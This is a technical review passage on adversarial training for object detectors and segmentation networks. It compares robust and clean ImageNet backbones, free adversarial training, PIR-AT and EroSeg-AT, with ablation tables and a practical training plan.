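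$$\text{average rise in loss under attack} \;\le\; 2 \cdot \max_j \|W_j\|_2 \cdot \mathrm{AS}$$

where W_j is the row of weights for class j. Stable features therefore guarantee a limited rise in loss, though the guarantee is loose. With the frozen CIFAR-100 model on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.98 and the largest row had length 4.4, so the bound allowed a rise of 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74. A detector's non-linear heads fall outside the theorem.

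The score is still useful for before-and-after comparisons of one model. When Nern and colleagues trained all the weights of that model, its score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.98 to 8.93 as its robustness disappeared. Raw scores are not comparable between networks because they depend on how large the features are. The fully trained ImageNet model had a higher score on CIFAR-10, 12.6, yet was far more robust. Dividing the score by the average length of the clean features removes most of this problem.

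For a detector, the score can be computed separately for C2, C3, C4 and C5 on the detection images, before and after training. A sharp rise in one map's score shows which block to freeze or train with a lower learning rate. If no map has become more sensitive and the detector still fails under attack, freezing more of the backbone will not help, because the backbone has not lost robustness. The weakness is then in how the pyramid and heads use the features, or in features that were never stable enough for detection.

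## Adversarial fine-tuning from a robust backbone

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the whole detector on perturbed images, so it can address weaknesses in the backbone, the pyramid or the heads. The pyramid and heads learn to use features that an attack has shifted, and the loss rises if the backbone becomes more sensitive to perturbations. Robustness still depends heavily on the settings. When Li and colleagues changed only the backbone's learning rate, AP50 under attack fell from 32.2 to 21.2.

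### The detector recipe

Li and colleagues leave the detector's architecture alone and change how it starts and how it trains:

1. Load a robust ImageNet backbone. The pyramid and heads start from random values as usual.
2. Use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Give the backbone a tenth of the learning rate of the other layers.
3. Train on perturbed images, with ε = 8/255 on PASCAL VOC and 4/255 on COCO.
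4. Create the perturbations with "free" adversarial training, using each batch m = 4 times in a row.

*PBCAT*, from an overlapping team, also combines a robust backbone with free training. For COCO, it uses a learning rate of 0.0001 and trains for 48 epochs. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations took 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR.

### How free adversarial training works

With ten-step PGD, each weight update costs eleven passes through the detector, where a pass is one forward and one backward computation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reduced this to one. The backward pass that computes the weight gradients already runs from the loss through almost every layer, so continuing it to the pixels adds little work. A single backward pass therefore gives two gradients:

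$$g_\theta = \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y), \qquad g_x = \nabla_x\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The first updates the weights and the second updates the perturbation:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\, g_\theta, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_x)\big)$$

Here τ is the learning rate. A detector that trains with AdamW replaces the first update with AdamW's own.

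One pass gives only one attack step, which is too weak, so the loop repeats both updates m times on each batch before loading the next. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total compute constant. With m = 4, for example, training runs for 12 epochs instead of 48, and each image still gets 48 passes.

For example, take m = 4, ε = 8/255 and a pixel value of 120, with δ starting at zero. The first pass uses 120. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the second pass uses 128. Suppose the gradient then changes sign, partly because the weights have also changed. The third pass goes back to 120, and if the sign stays the same, the fourth uses 112. The update to δ after the fourth pass isn't used on this batch, so a batch with m replays gets m − 1 attack steps of its own.

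The loop starts each batch with the perturbation left over from the previous one. *SORA* (2026), a newer method for fast adversarial training, relates this to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. Detection images vary in size, so the code has to crop or pad the old perturbation or start from zero. If it starts from zero, one weight update in four uses clean images.

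The full-size step calls for caution because steps that large also made AARD look robust when it wasn't. But Shafahi and colleagues tested their networks with longer attacks that took smaller steps. On CIFAR-10, their network with m = 8 had 86.0% clean accuracy, 46.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 46.2% under 100. A network trained with seven-step PGD scored 87.3%, 45.8% and 45.3% on the same three measures. Free training took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for PGD training.

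The method is "free" only in comparison with an ordinary run that has the same number of passes, and adversarial training may need more passes than ordinary training would. *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that the free method took over 200 epochs and more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can finish in minutes.

### What the detector ablations show

These are Li and colleagues' scores for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC under A_cls, the attack on the class loss.

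| Training | AP50 under A_cls |
|---|---|
| The recipe (AdamW, backbone at one tenth, m = 4) | 32.2 |
| Backbone at the full learning rate | 21.2 |
| Backbone frozen | 30.0 |
| SGD, backbone at the full learning rate | 29.0 |
| m = 2 | 25.7 |
| m = 6 | 31.1 |
| Ten-step PGD instead of free training | 32.4 |

**Learning rate.** With AdamW at the full rate, training the backbone was 8.8 points worse than freezing it. A backbone can therefore lose robustness even when the training images are perturbed. One likely reason is that the new heads start out random, so their first gradients carry little useful information, but AdamW still takes sizeable steps. If one backbone weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another has a gradient of 1, SGD (stochastic gradient descent) moves the first a thousandth as far as the second, while AdamW moves both by roughly the learning rate. This would explain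 why SGD at the full rate kept 29.0.

The frozen backbone is a surprisingly good baseline. Although the backbone had no detection training, the detector reached 93% of the recipe's score after its other layers were trained on perturbed images. Freezing saves less time here than in clean training because computing the attack still requires backpropagating through the whole backbone to the pixels.

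With two replays (m = 2), each batch gets only one attack step of its own, which probably explains the 6.5-point loss. Going from four replays to six strengthens the perturbations, but for the same number of passes, training visits each image a third fewer times. The score fell by 1.1 points, which may just be variation between runs.

Shafahi and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 33.9% at m = 2 to 41.2% at m = 4 and 46.8% at m = 8, then fell to 46.3% at m = 10. Clean accuracy fell throughout this range, from 91.5% to 83.9%. They also warn that replays could cause forgetting, since a network may go a long time without a useful example of some class. The best m was higher on CIFAR-10 than for the detector, perhaps because those classifiers had to learn robustness from scratch.

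Ten-step PGD gained 0.2 points but took about 20 times as much compute. For the same number of weight updates, the additional passes would make it only 11 times as much, so the PGD run probably also trained for longer. Few teams would use that much compute for 0.2 points when a better backbone can add several.

### PIR-AT for segmentation

Croce and colleagues call their method PIR-AT, for Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training. It starts with a robust backbone and a randomly initialized decoder, then trains the whole network on perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy loss. They don't use replays. Each weight update follows 2 or 5 full PGD steps at ε = 4/255, so it takes 3 or 6 passes.

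The step size is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 colour levels. The attack needs two such steps to reach the limit of four levels, so five leave it some steps for changing direction.

Unlike DDC-AT, PIR-AT uses no clean images. All of Croce and colleagues' networks use batches of 128 images, random flips and blur, and a learning rate that rises during a warm-up and then decays. The other main settings differ by network:

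| Network | Dataset | Optimiser and base learning rate | Backbone rate : decoder rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PASCAL VOC | SGD, 0.0005 | 1 : 10 | 50 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | PASCAL VOC | AdamW, 0.001 | equal | 50 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | ADE20K | AdamW, 0.001 | equal | 32 or 128 |
| Segmenter, ViT-S | ADE20K | SGD, 0.002 | equal | 32 or 128 |

The UPerNets are robust even though their backbones were trained without a reduced learning rate, which fits poorly with the detector ablation. Croce and colleagues used AdamW at ten times the learning rate in *PBCAT* and removed the original ConvNeXt recipe's layer decay, which gives earlier layers lower rates. Larger batches, the warm-up or the stronger training attack may have protected the backbone, but no experiment separates their effects. A lower backbone rate might also have made the UPerNets even more robust. The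 detector result is a good reason to test the backbone's learning rate, but it does not show that one tenth is right in every setting.

#### Steps and epochs

The next table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU for UPerNet with the robust ConvNeXt-T, under the SEA ensemble. The number of passes per image is epochs × (steps + 1).

| Dataset | Steps | Epochs | Passes per image | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
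| PASCAL VOC | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| ADE20K | 2 | 128 | 384 | 72.0 / 34.7 | 45.9 / 15.1 | 5.9 / 1.9 |
| ADE20K | 5 | 32 | 192 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
| ADE20K | 5 | 128 | 768 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |

On PASCAL VOC, the three extra attack steps double the training compute and lower clean mIoU by 0.7 points. They raise pixel accuracy by only 1.9 points at the training perturbation budget of 4/255 but by 21.5 points at 8/255, so a team that tests only at 4/255 would miss most of the benefit.

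On ADE20K, training with two attack steps instead of five is a poor way to save compute. The 32-epoch run with five steps takes half as many passes as the 128-epoch run with two, yet its pixel accuracy at 4/255 is 10.3 points higher. However, its mIoU is lower both at 4/255 and on clean images, where it is 25.2 against 34.7.

With five steps, going from 32 to 128 epochs raises mIoU at 4/255 from 13.7 to 17.2. This gain seems to come from better segmentation in general, because both networks keep 54% of their clean mIoU under attack. ADE20K has many rare classes, and mIoU gives each the same weight as common classes such as sky or wall, so the extra epochs probably help most with the rare ones. Pixel accuracy under attack, however, falls by 0.7 points at 4/255 and by 4.2 at 8/255. Segmenter behaves similarly, with clean mIoU rising from 26.0 to 28.7 while pixel accuracy at 8/255 falls from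 34.2% to 33.3%. A team that cares mainly about large regions such as road surface could reasonably stop at 32 epochs.

This recipe also works with the robust ResNet-50. After 50 epochs of five-step adversarial fine-tuning on PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet with this backbone scores 90.6 / 68.9 on clean images, 81.5 / 47.7 at 4/255 and 50.6 / 11.2 at 8/255.

### Stronger attack losses in training

Croce and colleagues found that training with the SEA losses gave no gain over plain cross-entropy, even though cross-entropy is a weak loss for attacking a segmentation network.

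They attribute this to the opposite goals of attack and training. An attacker wants to ignore pixels that are already misclassified, but the network has most to learn from them. The Jensen-Shannon gradient nearly vanishes on confidently misclassified pixels, so training on that loss would barely correct them, and training on masked cross-entropy would not correct them at all.

This argument applies only to the loss that updates the weights, so training could still use a better loss to guide the attack and cross-entropy to update the weights. But this mixed design would gain less than the SEA results on weak networks suggest. At 4/255, the trained UPerNet still labels almost nine in ten pixels correctly, so few misclassified pixels divert the attack from the others, and the choice of attack hardly changed the network's score.

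Song and colleagues trained with several attacks in eight combinations of network, dataset and number of steps. When tested against 20-step PGD, training with SegPGD gave a lower mIoU than training with plain PGD in seven of the eight combinations. Training with CosPGD gave a higher mIoU than plain PGD in four and a lower one in the rest. Testing with PGD may favour PGD training, but these results don't show that a specialised loss reliably helps.

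### EroSeg-AT

Song and colleagues built the adversarial training method EroSeg-AT on EroSeg, their attack that begins with uncertain pixels and spreads to confident ones. EroSeg-AT sums the losses on clean and perturbed images. They trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 backbones at ε = 8/255, using 3 or 7 attack steps. They do not mention a robust backbone or compare EroSeg-AT with PIR-AT.

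EroSeg-AT's reported average mIoU under attack is 30.86 with three steps and 34.00 with seven, compared with averages of 28.65 and 31.53 across four competing methods. The best of the four, RP-PGD, which concentrates on object regions and boundaries, averages 29.8 and 32.7, so EroSeg-AT leads it by a little over one point. Under 20 steps of PGD, the lead ranges from 0.5 to 1.8 points. EroSeg-AT's clean scores are also slightly higher in every setting.

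The test behind these numbers is weak. An undefended DeepLabv3 still has an mIoU of 5.5 on PASCAL VOC after 20 attack steps at 8/255. Croce and colleagues reduced an undefended UPerNet's mIoU to 0.6 at 1/255, an eighth of that perturbation size.

The step size may be part of the problem. Song and colleagues list a value α = 0.001, which appears to be the step size. If their test attacks also use it and start from the clean image, 10 steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, or 2.6/255, and 20 steps by at most 5.1/255. Both fall well short of the stated budget of 8/255. With the same step size, three-step training would use perturbations of less than 1/255. These limits would explain the good clean scores and the steep drop between 10 and 20 test steps.

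The mixed objective is also a concern because Halmosi and colleagues found almost no robustness in any network trained on half clean and half perturbed images. EroSeg-AT might still be a real improvement, but there is little reason to prefer it to PIR-AT until someone uses it to train a network from a robust backbone and tests the result with SEA or a similarly strong attack.

### A plan for a robust ResNet-50 and PASCAL VOC

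Suppose a team has the robust ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues and wants a Faster R-CNN for PASCAL VOC that resists perturbations at 8/255. The detector recipe suggests these settings:

- **Optimiser:** AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the pyramid and heads and 0.00001 for the backbone. The rate rises linearly over the first tenth of training.
- **Perturbation:** ε = 8/255 in raw colour values, steps of 8/255, m = 4, and the plain detection loss.
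- **Length:** 12 visits to each image, or 48 passes.

The base learning rate and the number of passes come from COCO, and the warm-up comes from segmentation, so the team should treat all three as starting points. With 16 images per batch, 48 passes over each of the 16,551 training images give about 50,000 weight updates. Ten-step PGD with the same number of updates would need 528 passes per image.

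A short run with the backbone frozen is worth doing first. It shows whether the pyramid and heads learn anything from perturbed images, and it gives a baseline score for the main run. The team could also use it to decide whether to update the batch-normalisation statistics, since updating them doubled AP50 under attack in FROD's clean training.

Before the main run, the team can check that the largest change in δ is exactly 8 colour levels and that one attack step, with the weights held fixed, clearly raises the loss on a batch. After every second visit during training, they can measure three scores on the same few hundred held-out images: clean AP50, AP50 under a single step of size ε, and AP50 under 20 steps of ε/4. All attacks should target the class loss.

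The single-step score is meant to detect catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists one-step attacks but loses most of its robustness to PGD. *SORA* lists this as a known failure of training with single-step perturbations. Replays make it less likely but don't rule it out. The team should keep the checkpoint with the best 20-step score, which may not be the last one.

| Mistake | Symptom |
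|---|---|
| Backbone learning rate too high | The main run scores below the frozen run under 20 steps, although its clean AP50 is fine |
| ordinary weights loaded by accident | Clean AP50 looks normal, but even the frozen run has little robustness |
| ε applied after normalisation | The largest change in the red channel is about 1.8 colour levels instead of 8 |
| Perturbation updated with the wrong sign | The loss on perturbed images is lower than on clean ones |
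| New random flip or crop between replays | δ no longer lines up with the image, so the loss hardly rises from one replay to the next |
| Too few replays | The single-step score is far above the 20-step score |
| Epochs not divided by m | Training takes four times as long as planned |
| Epochs divided by m, but not the learning-rate schedule | The learning rate never drops, and the loss levels off early |

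If the score is low and none of these symptoms appears, the fault may lie in the attack code or the evaluation. Li and colleagues have released their trained COCO detectors and training settings. Their ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN should score about 25.5 AP50 under A_cls at 4/255. If the team's own attack gives a very different score on those weights, the team should fix the evaluation before training further.

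## Robust starting backbone against adversarial training from a clean one

Adversarial training makes a detector somewhat robust even when its backbone starts with no robustness. To measure what a robust backbone adds, Li and colleagues, for detection, and Croce and colleagues, for segmentation, ran the same adversarial training from both robust and clean backbones. Starting from a robust backbone almost always gives better scores under attack, and usually better scores on clean images too. The size of the gain depends heavily on the rest of the training, and in one segmentation experiment a clean start caught up after six times as many epochs.

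### Detection on PASCAL VOC

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and SSD at ε = 8/255 with the plain detection loss and with the MTD and CWAT losses. Each cell shows AP50 on clean images, followed by AP50 under A_cls, the attack on the class loss.

| Detector and training loss | Clean start | Robust start |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, plain | 58.5 / 19.0 | 69.7 / 32.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, MTD | 60.0 / 18.2 | 70.0 / 30.8 |
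| Faster R-CNN, CWAT | 58.2 / 19.1 | 69.0 / 32.2 |
| SSD, plain | 54.8 / 20.7 | 58.2 / 25.2 |
| SSD, MTD | 55.3 / 19.6 | 58.3 / 25.1 |
| SSD, CWAT | 54.2 / 21.0 | 57.4 / 27.7 |

Starting from a robust backbone instead of a clean one improves Faster R-CNN by about 13 points under A_cls, regardless of the training loss, and by 11.5 to 12.9 points under the other two attacks. It also preserves more accuracy on clean images. An ordinary Faster R-CNN has an AP50 of 80.4 on these images, and adversarial training with the plain loss lowers it by 21.9 points from a clean backbone but only 10.7 from a robust one.

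SSD gains only 4.5 to 6.7 points under A_cls. Li and colleagues attribute the difference from Faster R-CNN to image size, since their Faster R-CNN takes 1000 × 600 images and their SSD takes 300 × 300. The two detectors also differ in many other ways, and no run changes only the resolution.

#### Matching the optimiser and learning rate

The two columns of the table differ in optimizer and learning rate as well as backbone. The robust-start Faster R-CNN was trained with AdamW and a reduced backbone learning rate, while the clean-start one was trained with SGD at the full rate. A separate set of runs removes this difference, all with the plain loss and the full backbone learning rate. The cells again give clean AP50 and AP50 under A_cls.

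| Source of the backbone weights | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 44.6 / 15.7 | 48.4 / 18.3 |
| Ordinary detector, already trained on PASCAL VOC | 58.5 / 19.0 | 54.2 / 20.0 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | 64.7 / 29.0 | 54.2 / 21.2 |

The middle row of this table, under SGD, is the clean start from the first table. Its backbone had already been through ordinary detection training, while the robust backbone had not. With SGD, the robust backbone still leads it by 10.0 points under attack. If the robust-backbone detector kept the same share of its AP50 under attack as the clean-start detector, its higher clean score would account for only about 2 of those points. The rest comes from keeping a larger share of its AP50 under attack.

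With AdamW, the robust backbone's lead shrinks to 1.2 points and the clean scores are equal. The learning-rate experiments showed that AdamW at the full learning rate damages the robust backbone, so little of its advantage is left by the end of training.

The 13.2-point gain for the plain loss therefore comes partly from the training settings. Swapping the backbone first adds 10.0 points, and then tuning the optimiser and learning rate adds 3.2. If AdamW at the full learning rate is introduced first, the backbone adds only 1.2 points, because the large gain then comes from lowering the learning rate. The lower rate helps by preserving robustness that only the robust backbone has, so neither split is the correct one.

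Li and colleagues do not report a run that starts from a clean backbone and trains it at a tenth of the learning rate, which would complete the comparison. Such a run would probably score poorly, because a clean backbone has to change a great deal to become robust.

The top row arguably gives the fairer comparison, because its clean backbone differs from the robust one only in ImageNet training. Under attack, the robust backbone scores higher than this clean one by 13.3 points with SGD and 2.9 with AdamW.

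### Detection on COCO

The COCO detectors trained at ε = 4/255 with ResNet-50 backbones. Each cell gives AP50 from a clean start, then from a robust start.

| Detector | Clean images | A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2 → 49.3 | 18.6 → 25.5 | 33.7 → 40.5 | 22.1 → 29.3 |
| FCOS | 35.6 → 46.6 | 17.7 → 25.2 | 33.9 → 44.4 | 16.6 → 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | 44.8 → 49.1 | 18.4 → 27.7 | 43.6 → 43.8 | 17.5 → 27.4 |

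Under A_cls, the gains are 6.9, 7.5 and 9.3 points, but for different reasons. FCOS becomes much more accurate in general, and its higher clean score accounts for 5.5 of its 7.5 points, by the same rough calculation as before. For DN-DETR, the clean score accounts for only 1.8 of the 9.3 points.

Starting from a robust backbone barely improves DN-DETR's AP50 under A_reg, the attack on the box loss. The attack lowers the clean-start version's AP50 by only 1.2 points, so there was little to gain. The robust-start version scores 4.3 points higher on clean images but loses 5.3 under attack, which leaves the two about level. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, the robust start raises the score under A_reg from 22.7 to 25.0. AP50 under A_reg alone therefore understates the benefit of the robust backbone for DN-DETR, which gains the most of the three detectors under A_cls.

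Most of the improvement is on large objects. Under A_cls, COCO-style AP rises by 6.7 to 9.6 points for large objects and by about 1.5 for small ones. The relative gains differ less, at roughly 45% to 55% for large objects and 35% for small ones, but small objects start from an AP of only 4 or 5.

The COCO comparison may have the same confound as the VOC one. Li and colleagues say the clean-start runs use the recipe of previous work but do not give the backbone's learning rate. If it was the full rate, some of the gain again comes from the training settings.

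#### Panoptic segmentation

Li and colleagues also trained PanopticFPN on COCO, starting from a robust ResNet-50, and measured a panoptic quality of 20.6 under A_cls at 4/255. The adversarially trained PanopticFPN of Daza and colleagues scored 15.9. Almost all of the difference is in the component score for finding segments, which rises from 20.0 to 26.1. The component score for outlines rises only from 72.0 to 72.6.

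The robust-start network faced the stronger attack, so the gap would probably be wider if both networks faced the same one. The gap still doesn't measure the effect of the backbone alone, because different teams trained the two networks and Li and colleagues did not train a clean-start version with their own code.

### Segmentation

Croce and colleagues used the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and schedule for both starts, so their comparison is better controlled. The two starts also very likely differ only by the adversarial training on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) began the adversarial training of their ConvNeXt-T from an ordinary one with 80.9% clean accuracy. The clean-start backbone in the segmentation study comes from the same team and has the same accuracy, so it is very likely the same network.

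The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU under the SEA ensemble, first for networks that started from a clean backbone and then for those that started from a robust one. All were trained at ε = 4/255.

| Network and dataset | Attack steps, epochs | Clean images | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, VOC | 2, 50 | 93.4 / 77.4 → 92.9 / 75.9 | 2.6 / 0.1 → 86.7 / 60.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 → 50.2 / 21.0 |
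| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, VOC | 5, 50 | 91.9 / 73.1 → 92.7 / 75.2 | 86.7 / 59.0 → 88.6 / 64.9 | 65.3 / 28.2 → 71.7 / 34.6 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S, VOC | 5, 50 | 92.4 / 74.6 → 93.1 / 76.6 | 88.1 / 61.6 → 89.1 / 66.0 | 68.5 / 30.5 → 71.0 / 36.4 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, ADE20K | 2, 128 | 73.4 / 36.4 → 72.0 / 34.7 | 0.4 / 0.0 → 45.9 / 15.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 → 5.9 / 1.9 |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, ADE20K | 5, 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 → 70.5 / 31.7 | 52.2 / 12.8 → 55.5 / 17.2 | 24.6 / 3.3 → 26.4 / 4.9 |
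| Segmenter, ViT-S, ADE20K | 5, 128 | 67.7 / 26.8 → 69.1 / 28.7 | 49.0 / 11.1 → 55.3 / 14.9 | 25.1 / 3.1 → 33.3 / 5.3 |

#### Two attack steps

With two-step training, only the networks that start from a robust backbone become robust. On PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy at 4/255 is 86.7% with a robust start and 2.6% with a clean one. On ADE20K, SEA reduces the clean-start network to 0.8% pixel accuracy at 1/255, a quarter of the perturbation size used in training.

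On clean images, a UPerNet trained only on clean VOC images scores 93.4 / 77.2, almost exactly the same as the two-step clean-start network after 50 epochs of training on perturbed images. The similarity may be a sign of catastrophic overfitting to the short training attack, but Croce and colleagues give no scores under the two-step attack that would confirm this.

They note that, in contrast, 50 epochs of two-step adversarial training from an ordinary classifier are enough on ImageNet. But 50 epochs are about 64 million image visits on ImageNet, and only about 425,000 on their VOC training set of 8,498 images. When they extended the two-step clean-start run on VOC to 300 epochs, it did become robust, with 86.5% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of 59.6 at 4/255.

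#### Five attack steps

Five-step adversarial training works from either a robust or a clean backbone, so starting from the robust one adds less. On VOC with ConvNeXt-T, it adds 1.9 points of pixel accuracy and 5.9 points of mIoU at 4/255. About 1.7 of the mIoU points come from better segmentation of clean images, and 4.2 from keeping a larger share of that clean score under attack. At 8/255, the robust backbone adds 6.4 points to both measures.

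At 4/255, starting from a robust backbone instead of a clean one therefore adds 84 points of pixel accuracy when adversarial training uses two attack steps, but only 2 points when it uses five. A paper that compares the two backbones only under a weak training attack will make the robust one look necessary.

The pattern is the same on ADE20K, with a larger effect on clean images. Starting from a robust backbone raises UPerNet's clean mIoU by 5.6 points and its mIoU at 4/255 by 4.4. Segmenter gains less on clean images (1.9 points) but gains 8.2 points of pixel accuracy at 8/255, so the benefit is not specific to convolutional backbones.

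No PSPNet comparison isolates the effect of the starting backbone. Croce and colleagues compare their PSPNet, which started from a robust backbone, with older ones that started from clean backbones and score 0.0% under attack at 4/255. But the older networks were also trained with three attack steps and on batches that were half clean, which alone could explain their failure.

### Higher ceiling or head start

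Starting from a robust backbone might only shorten training, in which case a clean start would reach the same robustness with enough further training. Or it might increase the robustness that training can reach, so that a clean start would level off at a lower score however long it trained. Both possibilities would give the same result after a short run, so only long runs can distinguish them.

Li and colleagues tried longer clean-start training for Faster R-CNN on VOC. AP50 under A_cls improved slightly, then levelled off far below the robust-start detector's 32.2. They describe the longest extension as "10×", which could mean ten times the usual training. But they also call the standard 24-epoch schedule "2×", so "10×" may mean 120 epochs, five times the usual length.

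The robust-start detector had stopped improving too. Doubling its schedule to 48 epochs raised clean AP50 from 69.7 to 70.1 but lowered AP50 under A_cls from 32.2 to 31.2, with similar losses under the other attacks. Li and colleagues call these modest gains, but only the clean score rose. Both starts appear to have plateaued, so the detection result looks like a difference in the best performance each can reach.

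The VOC segmentation results look more like a head start. These are the long clean-start runs of UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T beside the short robust-start ones:

| Test | Robust start, 2 steps, 50 epochs | Clean start, 2 steps, 300 epochs | Robust start, 5 steps, 50 epochs | Clean start, 5 steps, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9 / 75.9 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 92.8 / 75.5 |
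| 4/255 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 88.6 / 64.8 |
| 8/255 | 50.2 / 21.0 | 44.1 / 16.6 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 71.5 / 35.1 |
| 12/255 | 9.3 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 0.1 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 23.7 / 5.1 |

With five attack steps in training, 300 epochs from a clean start match 50 epochs from a robust start on clean images and at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. At 12/255, a gap of 4.4 points of pixel accuracy remains. Variation between training runs might explain this gap. Randomness in the attack cannot, since three repetitions of SEA on the robust-start network had a standard deviation of only 0.2 at that budget.

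This shows that the clean start can reach the level the robust start had after 50 epochs. The robust start might also have improved over 300 epochs, so the result doesn't show that both starts have the same limit. Croce and colleagues did train a network from the robust start for 300 epochs. They show some of its predicted masks and call it the most robust of their five-step models, but they give no scores for it. If that description is based on SEA scores, the robust start was still ahead after equal training.

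On ADE20K, models adversarially trained for 32 epochs from a robust backbone have higher mIoU under attack than models trained for 128 epochs from a clean one. At 4/255, UPerNet reaches 13.7 mIoU against 12.8, and Segmenter reaches 14.2 against 11.1. The clean-start models do better only on clean images, by less than one point of mIoU. No clean-start run goes beyond 128 epochs, so these results don't show whether longer training would close the gap under attack.

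#### Why the two studies don't give one answer

The long-run experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the outcome.

| | Detection (Li and colleagues) | Segmentation (Croce and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T |
| VOC training images | 16,551 | 8,498 |
| Training budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Training attack | free training in the recipe | 2 or 5 PGD steps per update |
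| Source of the clean-start weights | ordinary VOC detector | ordinary ImageNet classifier |
| Optimiser and backbone rate | differ between the starts | same for both starts |
| ImageNet accuracy of robust backbone at 4/255 | about 35% | 49.5% |
| Test | 20-step PGD, AP50 | SEA, pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU |

The training attack may explain the disagreement. In segmentation, the clean start caught up at 8/255 with five attack steps, but with two steps it was still 4.4 points of mIoU behind after six times as many epochs. Free training uses a few full-size attack steps and updates the weights between them, so a clean start may plateau below the robustness it would reach with a stronger attack. Replacing free training with ten-step PGD made almost no difference to the robust-start detector, but Li and colleagues don't report the same test from a clean start.

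The larger budget is another possible explanation. Perturbations at 8/255 are harder to learn from, and a model that starts from a clean backbone may never learn enough to benefit from them.

An experiment to settle the question would train the same network from a robust backbone and from a clean one, with the same attack and optimiser. It would tune the backbone's learning rate separately for each start and continue until both scores under attack stopped rising. Evaluating four or five checkpoints from each run would show whether the scores converge. Until someone does this for a detector, it is a reasonable working assumption that a robust start gives detectors a higher final score under attack, but the evidence comes from one architecture and one dataset.

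### The cost in image passes

Croce and colleagues say that starting from a robust backbone reduces training time by up to a factor of six. This figure compares 50 epochs with 300 and leaves out the adversarial training on ImageNet. Counting passes across all training images puts the ImageNet stage and the later training on the same scale.

Singh and colleagues list the numbers of epochs and attack steps used to train the ImageNet checkpoints, including Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images.

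| Training run | Epochs × passes per visit | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| VOC detection, free training | 24 × 1 | 0.4 million |
| VOC segmentation, 2 steps | 50 × 3 | 1.3 million |
| VOC segmentation, 2 steps | 300 × 3 | 7.6 million |
| VOC segmentation, 5 steps | 50 × 6 | 2.5 million |
| VOC segmentation, 5 steps | 300 × 6 | 15.3 million |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-S, 2 steps | 50 × 3 | 192 million |
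| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 3 steps | 100 × 4 | 512 million |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T, 2 steps | 300 × 3 | 1,150 million |

The robust-start UPerNet needed 2.5 million passes on VOC to match 15.3 million passes of clean-start training on VOC. It also needed 1,150 million passes of pretraining on ImageNet, which brought its total to about 75 times that of the clean start.

However, a pass on VOC takes more computation than one on ImageNet. The segmentation crops are 473 × 473 pixels and the ImageNet images 224 × 224, so the backbone processes about 4.5 times as many pixels per pass, and the decoder adds more work. After adjusting for pixel count alone, the robust route still takes about 17 times as much computation as starting from a clean backbone.

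The clean backbone also needs ImageNet training. The standard ConvNeXt recipe runs for 300 epochs, or 384 million passes, and Singh and colleagues then added 100 ordinary epochs, or 128 million passes, after changing the first block. The robust ConvNeXt-T went through the same training first, because Singh and colleagues begin adversarial training from ordinary weights, so these 512 million passes don't affect the difference between the two routes. Including them, the ImageNet stage takes about 1,660 million passes for the robust backbone, a little over three times the 512 million for the clean one.

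Ordinary training is worth doing before adversarial training, even though it does not make the backbone robust. In 50-epoch runs with the modified ConvNeXt-T, starting from ordinary weights instead of random ones raised accuracy at 4/255 from 37.6% to 42.2%.

The pass counts also weaken one of Li and colleagues' arguments. They conclude from the plateau that their gains did not come from training longer than previous work did. Their longest clean-start run had at most 4 million passes, all over the same 16,551 images, whereas the robust ResNet-50 had 512 million passes over 1.28 million images. The experiment rules out more training on VOC as an explanation, but it can't separate the effect of adversarial pretraining itself from that of adversarial training on a much larger and more varied set of images. That larger, more varied set may be why pretraining helps.

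### When the saving is real

A team that can download a suitable robust checkpoint doesn't need to pretrain a backbone, so it gets the full saving and can fine-tune UPerNet on VOC with 2.5 million passes instead of 15.3 million. The only extra work compared with a clean start is finding the right weight file. These figures exclude the robust backbone's pretraining, but nobody counts pretraining for ordinary backbones either.

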